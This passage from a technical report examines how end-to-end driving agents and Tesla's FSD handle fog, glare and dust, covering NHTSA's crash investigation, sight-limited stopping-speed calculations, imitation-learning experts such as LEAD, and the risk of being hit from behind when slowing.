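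The collision results also cannot show whether heavy weather leads to more collisions from behind. Sahu and colleagues report one total per agent across all three kinds of weather, without saying what the agent hit or whether another vehicle hit it. SimLingo's 71 collisions could include more from behind in the storm than in clear weather, or none from behind at all. The nuScenes collision rates don't separate hitting something from being hit either. If an agent plans to slow down in synthetic fog and a recorded car behind, which cannot react, overlaps its path, that counts as a collision just as if the agent had driven into something. Measuring the effect of weather on collisions from behind would take closed-loop tests with following traffic that reacts, and a count of collisions by weather and by which vehicle struck the other.

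## What has gone wrong on public roads in fog, dust and glare?

The best-documented failures in poor visibility involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. FSD uses only cameras to see the road ahead. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating nine crashes that happened with FSD on in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's publications suggest that the Teslas hit something ahead rather than being hit from behind, but the agency has described few of the crashes individually, and the fatal one almost certainly did not involve an end-to-end agent.

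### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after entering an area of poor visibility with FSD on. NHTSA suspected that the system failed "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions".

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected.

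The suspected defect also changed, and is now a failure of Tesla's degradation detection "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". A timely warning would be enough under this wording, whereas under the first, a car that kept up its speed in fog could count as defective even if it had warned the driver.

In the alleged failure, glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images, and FSD's degradation detection misses this or responds late. FSD keeps driving, and without a warning the driver sees no particular reason to take over. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or alert the driver until "immediately before the crash occurred". At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver warned one second before impact is 30 m from the obstacle, and will hit it at full speed if they need 1.5 seconds to start braking.

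NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's replies. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, and again gave a warning too late or not at all. NHTSA does not say how many of these crashes there were or make clear whether they are among the nine. They fit the pattern of missed detections in the tests with corrupted images.

### The fatal crash in Arizona

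The pedestrian died on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to police, in an Associated Press report carried by KQED, two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane just after 5 p.m. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two of its occupants got out to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman. Police date the crash to 27 November, but NHTSA dates it to 28 November.

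According to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, blinding sun glare caused the earlier collision. The same glare affected the Tesla's cameras, and the person supervising FSD was also facing the sun. FSD's safety case in poor visibility depends on a human taking over, but in glare or thick fog the human may not see much better than the software. A warning early enough for the driver to slow down would still have been useful.

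Futurism describes footage in which the car drives into the sunset at speed and veers left in response to a man waving it down. If FSD made that move, it could still detect a person close by, but it had not slowed down for the blocked road.

The Toyota's driver had a good reason to stop, but this left the car stationary on a fast road in glare, where an approaching vehicle hit it. An agent that stops on a motorway because its cameras are blinded could be hit in the same way.

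### Which crashes involved an end-to-end agent?

Tesla began giving ordinary customers version 12 of FSD, the first it described as end-to-end, in early 2024. The car in Arizona was therefore almost certainly running older software, in which neural networks interpreted the images but hand-written code did much of the planning. Version 12 at first worked only on city streets, and cars kept using the older software on highways until late 2024.

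The other three of the first four crashes happened between March and May 2024, according to Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes*. Those cars, all Model 3s, could have been running either kind of software, depending on the installed version and the type of road. NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version and road type in every crash, first in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) and again in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026). Tesla's answers are not public.

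NHTSA is also analysing six later incidents that may be related. Because they are more recent, they are more likely to involve end-to-end versions.

The older crashes are still relevant to end-to-end agents, because both kinds of software receive images from the same cameras and need some way to recognise when those images have become unreliable. The car may then drive differently, since an end-to-end agent can in principle still respond to a faint shape. NHTSA has not yet published anything that shows whether this helped in practice.

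### Tesla's degradation detection

When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it developed degradation detection and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update. Tesla reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it.

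Tesla judged that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Even for those three, the claim is weak, because a slightly earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it. NHTSA does not explain why Tesla left out the other six. Some may have involved a kind of glare or dust that the updated software also fails to detect, or the recordings may have been too poor to judge. NHTSA is concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

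In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks about two software components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the classification threshold. Both are therefore probably trained classifiers that score each view and respond when the score crosses a set value.

NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before the moment FSD switches off. The answers would show whether the driver gets a usable handover and whether the handover surprises drivers behind.

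In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also wants to know why, and what studies Tesla made of the effect on drivers. Tesla's reasons are not public. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, can easily miss a yellow message on a screen but would probably hear a chime. However, drivers learn to ignore a chime that often sounds for no good reason.

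### Fewer false alarms, more missed hazards?

The sixteenth of the letter's 24 requests concerns the conflict between the two kinds of collision. NHTSA asks about every FSD update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking or slowing in poor visibility. For each update, Tesla must describe the method, give counts of correct and incorrect detections, and report any trade-offs, such as more missed detections.

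A made-up example shows why such a trade-off is likely. Suppose the cameras' view is really poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the car slows down whenever the classifier raises an alarm. Over 100,000 minutes, two settings of the threshold might give these results:

| Setting | Poor minutes recognised | Poor minutes missed | False alarms in good minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (recognises 95%, false alarm in 1% of good minutes) | 95 | 5 | 999 |
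| Strict (recognises 70%, false alarm in 0.1% of good minutes) | 70 | 30 | 100 |

With the sensitive setting, more than nine in ten alarms are false, because good visibility is much more common than bad. The strict setting removes 899 unnecessary slowdowns, each of which could have surprised a driver behind, but it also leaves the car driving without a warning for 25 more minutes of poor visibility.

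The strict setting causes fewer collisions only if a missed minute is less than about 36 times (899 / 25) as likely to end in a collision as a false slowdown. The counts that NHTSA has requested would be enough to fill in a table like this one for Tesla's real software, but they would not include the two collision risks, which depend on speed, fog thickness and who is following.

Moving the threshold always reduces one of the two errors and increases the other, but more training examples or better labels can reduce both. That is presumably why NHTSA asks which technique Tesla used. The question does not prove that Tesla made its cars less cautious in fog, or that such a change caused any of the nine crashes.

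On 2 July 2026, the day of the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into false braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This is some evidence that unexpected braking seldom causes harm, but the agency was judging those cars in general, and in fog a following driver may notice the braking later. Teslas have also been hit while stopped in live freeway lanes (Popa, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, 2026).

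A Tesla that slowed in fog with FSD on and was struck from behind would count as a crash under NHTSA's definition. The definition covers any impact between the Tesla and another road user, whichever struck the other, and even a collision between other vehicles if the Tesla's braking contributed to it. The published documents do not show whether any of the nine crashes happened this way, because they do not describe most of them individually.

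### Why ordinary rain is mostly missing

NHTSA does not list rain among the conditions in these crashes, but that doesn't show that FSD copes well with it. Both information requests define reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear". According to a footnote, wipers may clear "general rain" and headlights may deal with darkness. A crash in an ordinary downpour might therefore not be counted.

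Wipers can clear the windscreen, but they don't reduce haze, spray or reflections on a wet road, or clean cameras mounted elsewhere on the car.

The footnote isn't a strict rule, though. It also says that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera, yet glare is one of the investigation's main subjects. Very heavy rain could presumably qualify too.

### Tesla's account

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times. It has also said it has improved what the cameras can see. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability. Tesla claims this eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's summary in the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

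Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the company's driving network receives the camera sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. This could help because processing can remove small differences in brightness. Suppose a car in fog is 1% brighter or darker than a mid-grey background. The difference is about one level in a picture with 256 brightness levels, but about 20 levels in a raw reading with 4,096, which a network could detect if the sensor's noise is low enough.

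However, raw readings cannot restore detail the sensor never recorded. If the sun drives a pixel to its maximum, the raw value is that maximum. A shorter exposure may prevent this, but it makes the dark parts of the scene noisier. "Eliminates" is therefore a very strong word for glare in general, and Tesla has published no measurements to support it. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for an assessment of whether the change would have helped in each crash.

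Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* reports further steps that Tesla executives described on the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026. Lars Moravy, who heads vehicle engineering, said Tesla had changed the cameras some months earlier. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said recent software makes FSD unavailable when a camera's view is obscured by "residue buildup, or what have you". This is a sensible way to handle dirt that is already on the glass when the trip begins. It helps less when a car travelling at 110 km/h meets a dust cloud or low sun, because switching FSD off then means handing a moving car to a driver who may be unprepared.

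A driver's readiness to take over depends partly on what Tesla has told the public. NHTSA lists 15 statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. One is a Tesla post that reads "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video in which FSD is said to struggle in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over when visibility gets worse. It is not known whether any of the drivers in the nine crashes had read them.

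In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave the agency during the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) speculates that the document shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. The contents are secret, so this is a guess from the document's title. The article also quotes Musk's argument for using cameras alone, on the grounds that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful signal, although he conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better.

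### Nine crashes out of how many?

Nobody can work out a rate from nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles, because the number of miles those vehicles have driven in fog, dust or glare is not public. The vehicle count includes every vehicle NHTSA believes to be equipped with FSD, however rarely its owner uses it.

Even a complete reply to the July letter would not fill this gap, because NHTSA asks for monthly mileage with FSD, with other driver assistance and with manual driving, but not for mileage by weather. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same conditions.

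The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

Tesla blacks out almost everything in the public versions of the reports that do arrive, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, so they are of little use to outsiders. Tesla's own safety statistics are no substitute. Senator Markey's office (2026) called them misleading and incomplete in a June letter to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation.

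The nine crashes may understate how dangerous the software would be without a supervising driver, because drivers who noticed the fog and braked may have prevented others. But drivers can also cause a crash after taking over. In 2024 NHTSA asked about crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and in 2026 it shortened this window to 15 seconds. If FSD hands over in a fog bank and the driver crashes 20 seconds later, only the 2024 definition includes the crash.

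### The case in December 2026

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. By 5 December no reply had become public, and NHTSA had neither closed the case nor announced a recall. Tesla may well have answered privately, since the letter allows it to request more time and to mark material as confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in a separate case about the Cybercab robotaxi, the public version of Tesla's reply contained no information.

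According to the Chinese account 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, adjusts how it controls the car's speed in bad weather. The article is labelled as AI-generated and includes no measurements, so it is weak evidence. If the change is real, the car could hit things less often, surprise drivers behind it more often, or both. The crashes that NHTSA is studying happened before the change. The agency usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case would be by September 2027.

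## How slowly should an agent drive when it cannot see far, and how does it learn to?

An agent should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can reliably detect an obstacle. If that distance is 50 m and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², the limit is about 65 km/h. An agent trained by imitation has no such limit built in. It may slow down in fog because its expert did, because training rewarded it for doing so, or because a separate rule caps its speed. One widely used expert in the CARLA simulator drove at the same speed in all weather, and its successor lowers its speed by at most 1.75 m/s when visibility is poor.

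### The speed limit set by sight

Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance d. The car covers v·t during the reaction time t, and then needs another v²/(2a) to stop if it brakes at a rate a. It stops in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

Solving for the speed gives

v_max = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad).

With 50 m of visibility, braking at 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the maximum speed is 18.1 m/s, or 65 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, closer to that of a surprised human driver, it falls to 14.9 m/s, or 54 km/h. These are only upper limits, and the calculation doesn't account for whether the drivers behind expect such speeds.

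Driving slightly too fast matters more than it seems to. A car travelling at 72 km/h is only 7 km/h above the first limit, but it still hits the obstacle at 32 km/h. At 90 km/h, it hits at 65 km/h. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and a slightly faster car hits the obstacle before it can cover them.

The distance d depends on the agent as well as the fog. If an agent in 50 m visibility first detects a car at 25 m, where 22% of the contrast is left, its limit is 44 km/h. A speed rule based on the visibility reported by a weather station would allow 65 km/h, which is much too fast for this agent.

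A moving car ahead leaves more room to stop, because it keeps moving forward while it brakes. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap only has to cover the follower's reaction distance, about 9 m at 18 m/s. That gap is too short if the leading car hits something, or swerves and reveals a stopped car. On a road too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car uses up part of the visible distance. Each car must then be able to stop within half of it, so 50 m of sight again allows only 44 km/h.

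Reaction time also varies between agents. It depends on how long the software takes to detect and classify what is ahead (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). Sahu and colleagues measured the computing time of their work-zone agents on one graphics card. BF++ with a camera took about 10 milliseconds per image, TransFuser++ took 51 and SimLingo took 727. A car at 18 m/s travels 13 m in 727 milliseconds. CARLA can pause the simulated world while an agent computes, so this delay may not affect the driving score. In fog, an agent may also need several images before it responds to a faint shape, which lengthens its reaction time further.

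### Less grip, lower speed

A car's maximum deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient between tyres and road multiplied by 9.8 m/s². *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* gives a coefficient of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. The table shows the resulting speed limits in km/h for a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

| Friction coefficient | Hardest braking | 25 m of sight | 50 m of sight | 100 m of sight |
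|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.4 m/s² | 57 | 86 | 126 |
| 0.4 | 4 m/s² | 44 | 65 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 2 m/s² | 33 | 47 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 1 m/s² | 24 | 34 | 49 |

Halving the grip from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the safe speed about as much as halving the visible distance. Heavy rain may reduce both at once, and an agent that judges only how far it can see would then still drive too fast.

Bends reduce the limit again, because the tyres use the same grip for steering and braking. With a coefficient of friction of 0.3, the tyres can provide at most 2.94 m/s² of acceleration. A car taking a bend of 50 m radius at 10 m/s needs 2 m/s² to turn. Because the turning and braking accelerations are at right angles, this leaves √(2.94² − 2²), or about 2.2 m/s², for braking.

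### Copying human drivers

An agent that learns from recordings of people will slow down in fog about as much as those people did. The Max Planck Society's *Foggy perception slows us down* reports experiments in which drivers averaged 85 km/h in good visibility and 70 km/h in severe fog. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a car at 70 km/h needs 76 m to stop. An agent that copied these drivers would be going too fast whenever it could see less than 76 m ahead.

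When the researchers instead reduced visibility equally at all distances, as a misted windscreen does, the average speed rose to 100 km/h. They theorize that drivers judge speed from how fast the visible parts of the scene seem to move. Fog hides the distant parts, which seem to move slowly, and leaves the faster-moving near parts visible, so drivers overestimate their speed and slow down. If this is right, people's caution in fog is partly a side effect of how they perceive motion, and there is no reason to expect it to match the stopping distance. An agent trained on recordings of people driving behind a misted windscreen could learn to speed up as contrast falls.

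### LEAD, an expert that slows in bad weather

A rule-based expert in a simulator could follow the sight limit exactly, because the simulator can supply the fog density and the grip. But PDM-Lite, the expert that TransFuser++ and SimLingo are based on, drove at the same speed in rain, fog and clear conditions, according to Nguyen. An agent that copied it perfectly would not slow down for fog.

Nguyen and colleagues revised PDM-Lite so that a camera-based student could copy it more easily, and called the resulting expert LEAD. LEAD drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain because the student perceives less reliably then. In *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues add that LEAD also slows down in fog. It first calculates a target speed from the speed limit, the distance to other road users and any predicted collisions, then lowers that speed for poor visibility.

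The expert slows only slightly for poor visibility. All the reductions combined, including those for hidden junctions and narrow streets lined with parked cars, come to at most 1.75 m/s, so the expert still reaches 23.7 km/h where the limit is 30 km/h. The supplement gives no separate figure for weather. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid an overly cautious expert, partly because CARLA's scoring penalises excessive caution.

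Slowing by 1.75 m/s is reasonable at city speeds. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a car stops within 13 m from 30 km/h and within 9 m from 23.7 km/h, so it often has room to stop from either speed even in thick fog. On faster roads, this cut is too small. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports that PDM-Lite's target speeds went up to 72 km/h. Slowing by 1.75 m/s from there leaves 66 km/h, which is about right when the agent can see 50 m ahead but far above the 44 km/h from which it could stop within 25 m.

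The student also has to learn this small difference from the images. The TransFuser++ that Zimmerlin and colleagues trained predicts its target speed by spreading weight over eight fixed speeds, including 4, 8 and 10 m/s. A target of 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) puts 83% of the weight on 8 m/s and 17% on 10 m/s. A target of 23.7 km/h (6.58 m/s) puts 36% on 4 m/s and 64% on 8 m/s. To slow for fog, the student must learn to shift the weight in this way when the image looks foggy.

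### Caution that the student can understand

Nguyen writes that LEAD slows early and keeps a wide margin near obstacles in good daylight, but approaches them faster and with a tighter margin in fog, rain or darkness. He does not say why. A likely reason is that the student cannot yet see the obstacle when an early slowdown would begin, so it would learn to brake without a visible cause. This may make the expert easier to copy, but it leaves less room for error when detection is already late.

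An experiment with pedestrians supports that explanation. The expert, PDM-Lite, slowed early for people about to step out from behind parked cars, when they were hardly visible in the image. Zimmerlin and colleagues made it brake later and harder, so that it stopped about 4 m from a clearly visible pedestrian. Agents trained on the adjusted expert hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own collision rate did not change.

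An agent learns caution from an expert more easily when it can see why the expert is being cautious. It can learn to drive more slowly in fog because the fog is visible, but it learns little from an expert that slows down only for a stopped car hidden by the fog.

### How much did LEAD help?

Nguyen and colleagues trained the same network separately on equal amounts of data from PDM-Lite and from LEAD. Using LEAD's data instead of PDM-Lite's raised the driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive's short routes. Each score is an average over three trained models.

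According to LEAD's *FAQ*, scores typically vary between runs by 5 to 7 points on Longest6 v2 and by 1 to 2 on Bench2Drive. The 11.5-point gain on the long routes is well above that variation, especially for an average of three models. The 1.4-point gain on the short routes is within it, and so is much weaker evidence.

Neither gain shows how much slowing in bad weather helped, because the expert changed in many ways at once. LEAD also ignores road users whom the student cannot see, brakes for visible hazards nearby, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns. Nguyen describes fixing a bug that had made PDM-Lite drive about 20 km/h above the speed limit in some situations. That excess is about three times the largest speed reduction for poor visibility (6.3 km/h). To isolate the weather rule's effect, researchers would have to train a student on LEAD with only that rule removed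 and compare the scores in each kind of weather.

Spanogianopoulos and Ahiska (2026), in *E2ETrADS*, also trained an agent in CARLA on an expert that adapts to the weather. Their agent adjusts its speed to keep the car under control. In bad weather, it committed fewer infractions, missed fewer turns and left its lane less often than TransFuser, an earlier relative of TransFuser++. This is encouraging, but the two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much slowing down helped.

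### Rewarding an agent for slowing down

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. The reward usually combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions. The agent can learn on its own to slow down in fog, but only if doing so earns more reward during training.

Driving through 1 km of fog takes 40 seconds at 25 m/s and about 55 seconds at 18.1 m/s. Suppose a stopped car blocks the lane once every 10,000 km, and that the faster agent always hits it and the slower one never does. Slowing down then adds about 15 seconds per kilometre, or 150,000 seconds for each collision avoided. If the penalty for a collision is worth less than 150,000 seconds of progress, the agent gets more reward by driving fast and occasionally crashing.

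Even with a large enough penalty, an agent might train for a long time without meeting a stopped car in fog, because such obstacles are rare. Developers can add more of them, but if they add too many, the agent may learn to drive too slowly for real roads. The agent must also learn from images or other sensor data that the fog degrades. If it receives exact positions from the simulator, as some expert agents do, fog hides nothing from it and slowing down only loses time.

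### Limiting the speed with a separate rule

Developers can also leave the network unchanged and cap its speed. BF++, the work-zone agent, uses the rule v = √(2a(d − 3)) with a = 2 m/s². This closely resembles the sight limit, except that d is the distance to an obstacle the LiDAR has detected, not the distance at which the sensors would detect one if it were there.

The difference matters when a sensor misses something. Sahu and colleagues' formula limits the speed only if the LiDAR registers at least four points in the corridor ahead. If fog weakens the returning pulses so much that only two points remain, the formula does not slow the car.

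In CARLA, where weather does not affect the LiDAR, this hardly matters. The rule uses points up to 35 m ahead, which would allow a speed of √(2 × 2 × 32) = 11.3 m/s, and BF++'s top speed is 8.9 m/s. The car therefore stays within its sight limit as long as the LiDAR's range does not shrink.

On a motorway, the same rule could fail badly. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s in fog and first detects a stopped vehicle 25 m away. The rule immediately lowers the permitted speed to 9.4 m/s, but with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the car still hits the vehicle at 28.6 m/s, or 103 km/h. A sight limit would have held the car to 12.3 m/s before it detected the stopped vehicle.

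A sight limit needs a continuous estimate of how far the sensors can see. LEAD's expert computes something similar when it approaches a junction. Nguyen and colleagues define the score as

s = (q / d_max) · (|P_vis| / |P|).

Here q is the distance to some of the farthest relevant points in the camera's view, d_max is a maximum distance, and the last factor is the share of valid points that pass the filters for height, distance and object type. The score falls when walls or parked vehicles block the view. But the expert calculates it from the simulator's exact depth data, which fog should not affect. A real agent would have to estimate its visual range from degraded images, for example from how far ahead it can still detect lane markings.

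*VLM-CASE* (2026) describes a system that adapts its driving limits to visibility and grip. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and describe them in words, assesses the road surface and visibility from the front camera. The system uses this assessment to set limits on braking, steering and following distance, and a conventional controller drives within them. The system is not end-to-end, but developers could apply similar limits to an end-to-end agent's plan.

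In CARLA, adapting to grip raised the success rate on snow with no car ahead from 33% to 100%, because the car took bends at a moderate speed. When the car followed another at constant speed, its average gap grew from 24 m in clear daylight to 48 m on the darkest night, while controllers without this adaptation kept a fixed gap. The system completed all 54 trials of an emergency-braking task, while a controller with fixed limits completed 82%.

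These results show that the limits help when the model judges the conditions correctly. However, the model relies on camera images, which fog and glare degrade, and some ice is almost invisible. The model also runs separately from the faster control loop to avoid delaying it. A car that enters a fog bank at 18 m/s travels 18 m for every second the new limits take to arrive.

### Why an agent may keep its speed in fog

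The simplest explanation for an agent that doesn't slow down in poor visibility is that the expert it learned from ignores the weather, but an agent can also fail to slow down even if its expert does slow down. One reason is that thick fog is rare in ordinary recordings. Suppose 1% of the training images show thick fog, and the agent's predicted speed is wrong by 5 m/s in those images and by 0.5 m/s in the rest. Its average error is then about 0.55 m/s, barely more than the 0.5 m/s it would be if the agent handled fog as well as everything else.

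Adding foggy recordings to the training data helps only if they show the right behaviour. Nguyen added 30 weather settings, some of them foggy, to the 21 in the earlier dataset. The simulator uses one setting for each route, so an expert on a foggy route is normally in fog from the start. These recordings can teach an agent how fast to drive in fog, but they contain few examples of a car entering fog at full speed and slowing down.

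Without those examples, the agent can learn the shortcut of keeping its current speed, which produces few errors on recordings from steady fog. An agent that has learned this won't slow down if it enters fog at 100 km/h.

Nguyen and colleagues report that on NAVSIM, a simple network that uses only the car's own motion still scores 65.6 out of 100, while the camera-based agent LTF scores 83.8 and human drivers score 94.5.

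Training can also give too little weight to moments when slowing down matters. TransFuser++ originally gave common speeds less weight than rare ones. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that an error when the expert wanted to stop counted about one-sixteenth as much as an error at 16 m/s. Many of these stops were uninteresting waits at red lights, but others were for pedestrians. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 on a set of short routes.

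They also tried keeping mainly the images in which the expert's target speed or path was changing. This left about half the data, and the score on CARLA's secret test routes rose slightly, from 5.2 to 5.6. A filter like this would keep the moments when an expert slows at the edge of a fog bank, if the recordings contain any.

An agent may brake too late because its expert always braked early. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a night-time run in which a pedestrian was barely visible until the headlights reached them, a few images before the collision. The expert, PDM-Lite, would have slowed down earlier because it knew the pedestrian's position. So the agent had probably never seen a pedestrian appear that close while the car was still moving fast, and had not learned to brake in that situation. An expert that knows where everything is could leave the same gap in training for fog, where a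 stopped car may also become visible only when it is close.

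## When does slowing down make a collision from behind more likely?

Slowing down becomes dangerous when drivers behind see the agent's car too late to match its speed, or follow too closely to react when it brakes. Suppose traffic is moving at 90 km/h and visibility is 50 m. If the agent drives at a steady 60 km/h, an alert driver approaching from behind has room to slow down. If the agent has stopped in the lane, the same driver needs 116 m to stop and hits the car at about 80 km/h.

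### Driving steadily below the speed of traffic

Suppose the agent drives at a constant speed and another driver approaches from behind, faster by Δv. The follower's limit has the same form as the agent's own sight limit, with the speed difference in place of the speed, because the follower only has to slow to the agent's speed. If the driver first sees the agent's car at distance D, reacts after a time t and brakes at a rate a, there is no collision as long as

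Δv·t + Δv²/(2a) ≤ D.

The largest difference the follower can absorb is therefore

Δv_max = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aD).

In this example, traffic moves at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the follower reacts in 1.5 seconds, the agent reacts in 0.5 seconds, and both brake at 4 m/s². In 50 m visibility, the follower can slow by 14.9 m/s before reaching the agent, so the agent must drive at 10.1 m/s or more to avoid being hit. The agent can stop within the distance it can see at speeds up to 18.1 m/s. Any steady speed between 10.1 and 18.1 m/s therefore satisfies both limits.

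| Visibility | Slowest speed the follower can absorb | Agent's own sight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.1 m/s (8 km/h) | 26.4 m/s (95 km/h) |
| 50 m | 10.1 m/s (36 km/h) | 18.1 m/s (65 km/h) |
| 40 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 32 m | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 20 m | 17.0 m/s (61 km/h) | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |

When visibility falls below about 32 m, no speed is safe with respect to both obstacles ahead and the driver behind. In 20 m visibility, for example, the agent would have to drive below 39 km/h to stop for an obstacle and above 61 km/h to be safe from the driver behind.

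The calculation assumes that the follower is alert, has not slowed down for the fog, stays in the lane and can see exactly as far as the agent can. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. Road engineers often allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react, as McCann and Fontaine do in *Investigation of Driver Speed Choice and Crash Characteristics During Low Visibility Events* (2016). With that figure, the range closes at 36 m. On a road so slippery that both cars can brake at only 2 m/s², the range closes at 51 m. But if the traffic slows to 20 m/s, the range stays open down to 22 m.

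A follower may also see the car without noticing how fast the gap is closing. In *The Influence of Fog on Motion Discrimination Thresholds in Car Following*, Caro, Cavallo and colleagues (2007) found that drivers responded more slowly when the contrast between a vehicle's outline and its background was 5% or less. Visibility distance is defined as the distance at which 5% contrast remains, so the follower is likely to react slowly at the same distance where the formula's reaction time begins.

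### Lights can reopen the range

The two limits can use different distances, because the agent has to see whatever is in the road, which may be unlit, while the follower only has to see the agent's rear lights. In 20 m visibility, there is again a range between the two limits if the follower can see those lights from at least 47 m.

At night, ordinary tail lamps can give a following driver enough warning in fog. *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (White and Jeffery, 1980) estimates that when a driver can see a tail lamp from about 150 m, they can see the outline of a vehicle from only about 50 m. A following driver with 150 m of warning could in theory stop even for a stationary car.

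By day, a driver can usually see a vehicle's outline from farther away than an ordinary tail lamp, because the fog is bright. The light that reaches a driver from a lamp of intensity I at distance d is I·exp(−βd)/d², and the driver sees the lamp if this exceeds a threshold that rises with the brightness of the background. With White and Jeffery's threshold for an overcast day, in 50 m visibility a tail lamp of 2 candela can be seen from about 35 m and a rear fog lamp of 200 candela from about 80 m. With the fog lamp on, the example still has a safe speed until visibility falls to about 22 m, instead of 32 m. But the threshold comes from research on aircraft pilots, and White and Jeffery warn that it may overstate how well ordinary drivers see.

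### How fast do people drive in fog?

White and Jeffery recorded traffic on the M4 motorway in England over the winter of 1977–78. Average daytime speeds stayed near 100 km/h until visibility fell to about 200 m, then dropped to roughly 75 km/h at 150 m. Most drivers could still have stopped within the distance they could see. When visibility was around 200 m, the average speed was about 5 km/h higher than in clear weather, which White and Jeffery think may be because drivers misjudge distance or speed in fog.

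In much thicker fog, drivers can slow down and still be going too fast to stop within the distance they can see. McCann and Fontaine studied a mountain section of Interstate 77 in Virginia where such fog is common. At the foggiest site, average speeds fell from 107 km/h in clear conditions to 82 km/h when visibility was between 47 and 76 m. At the lower end of that band, their stopping-distance formula gave a maximum of only 40 km/h. About 98% of vehicles exceeded the formula's speed, and 92% exceeded it by more than 16 km/h.

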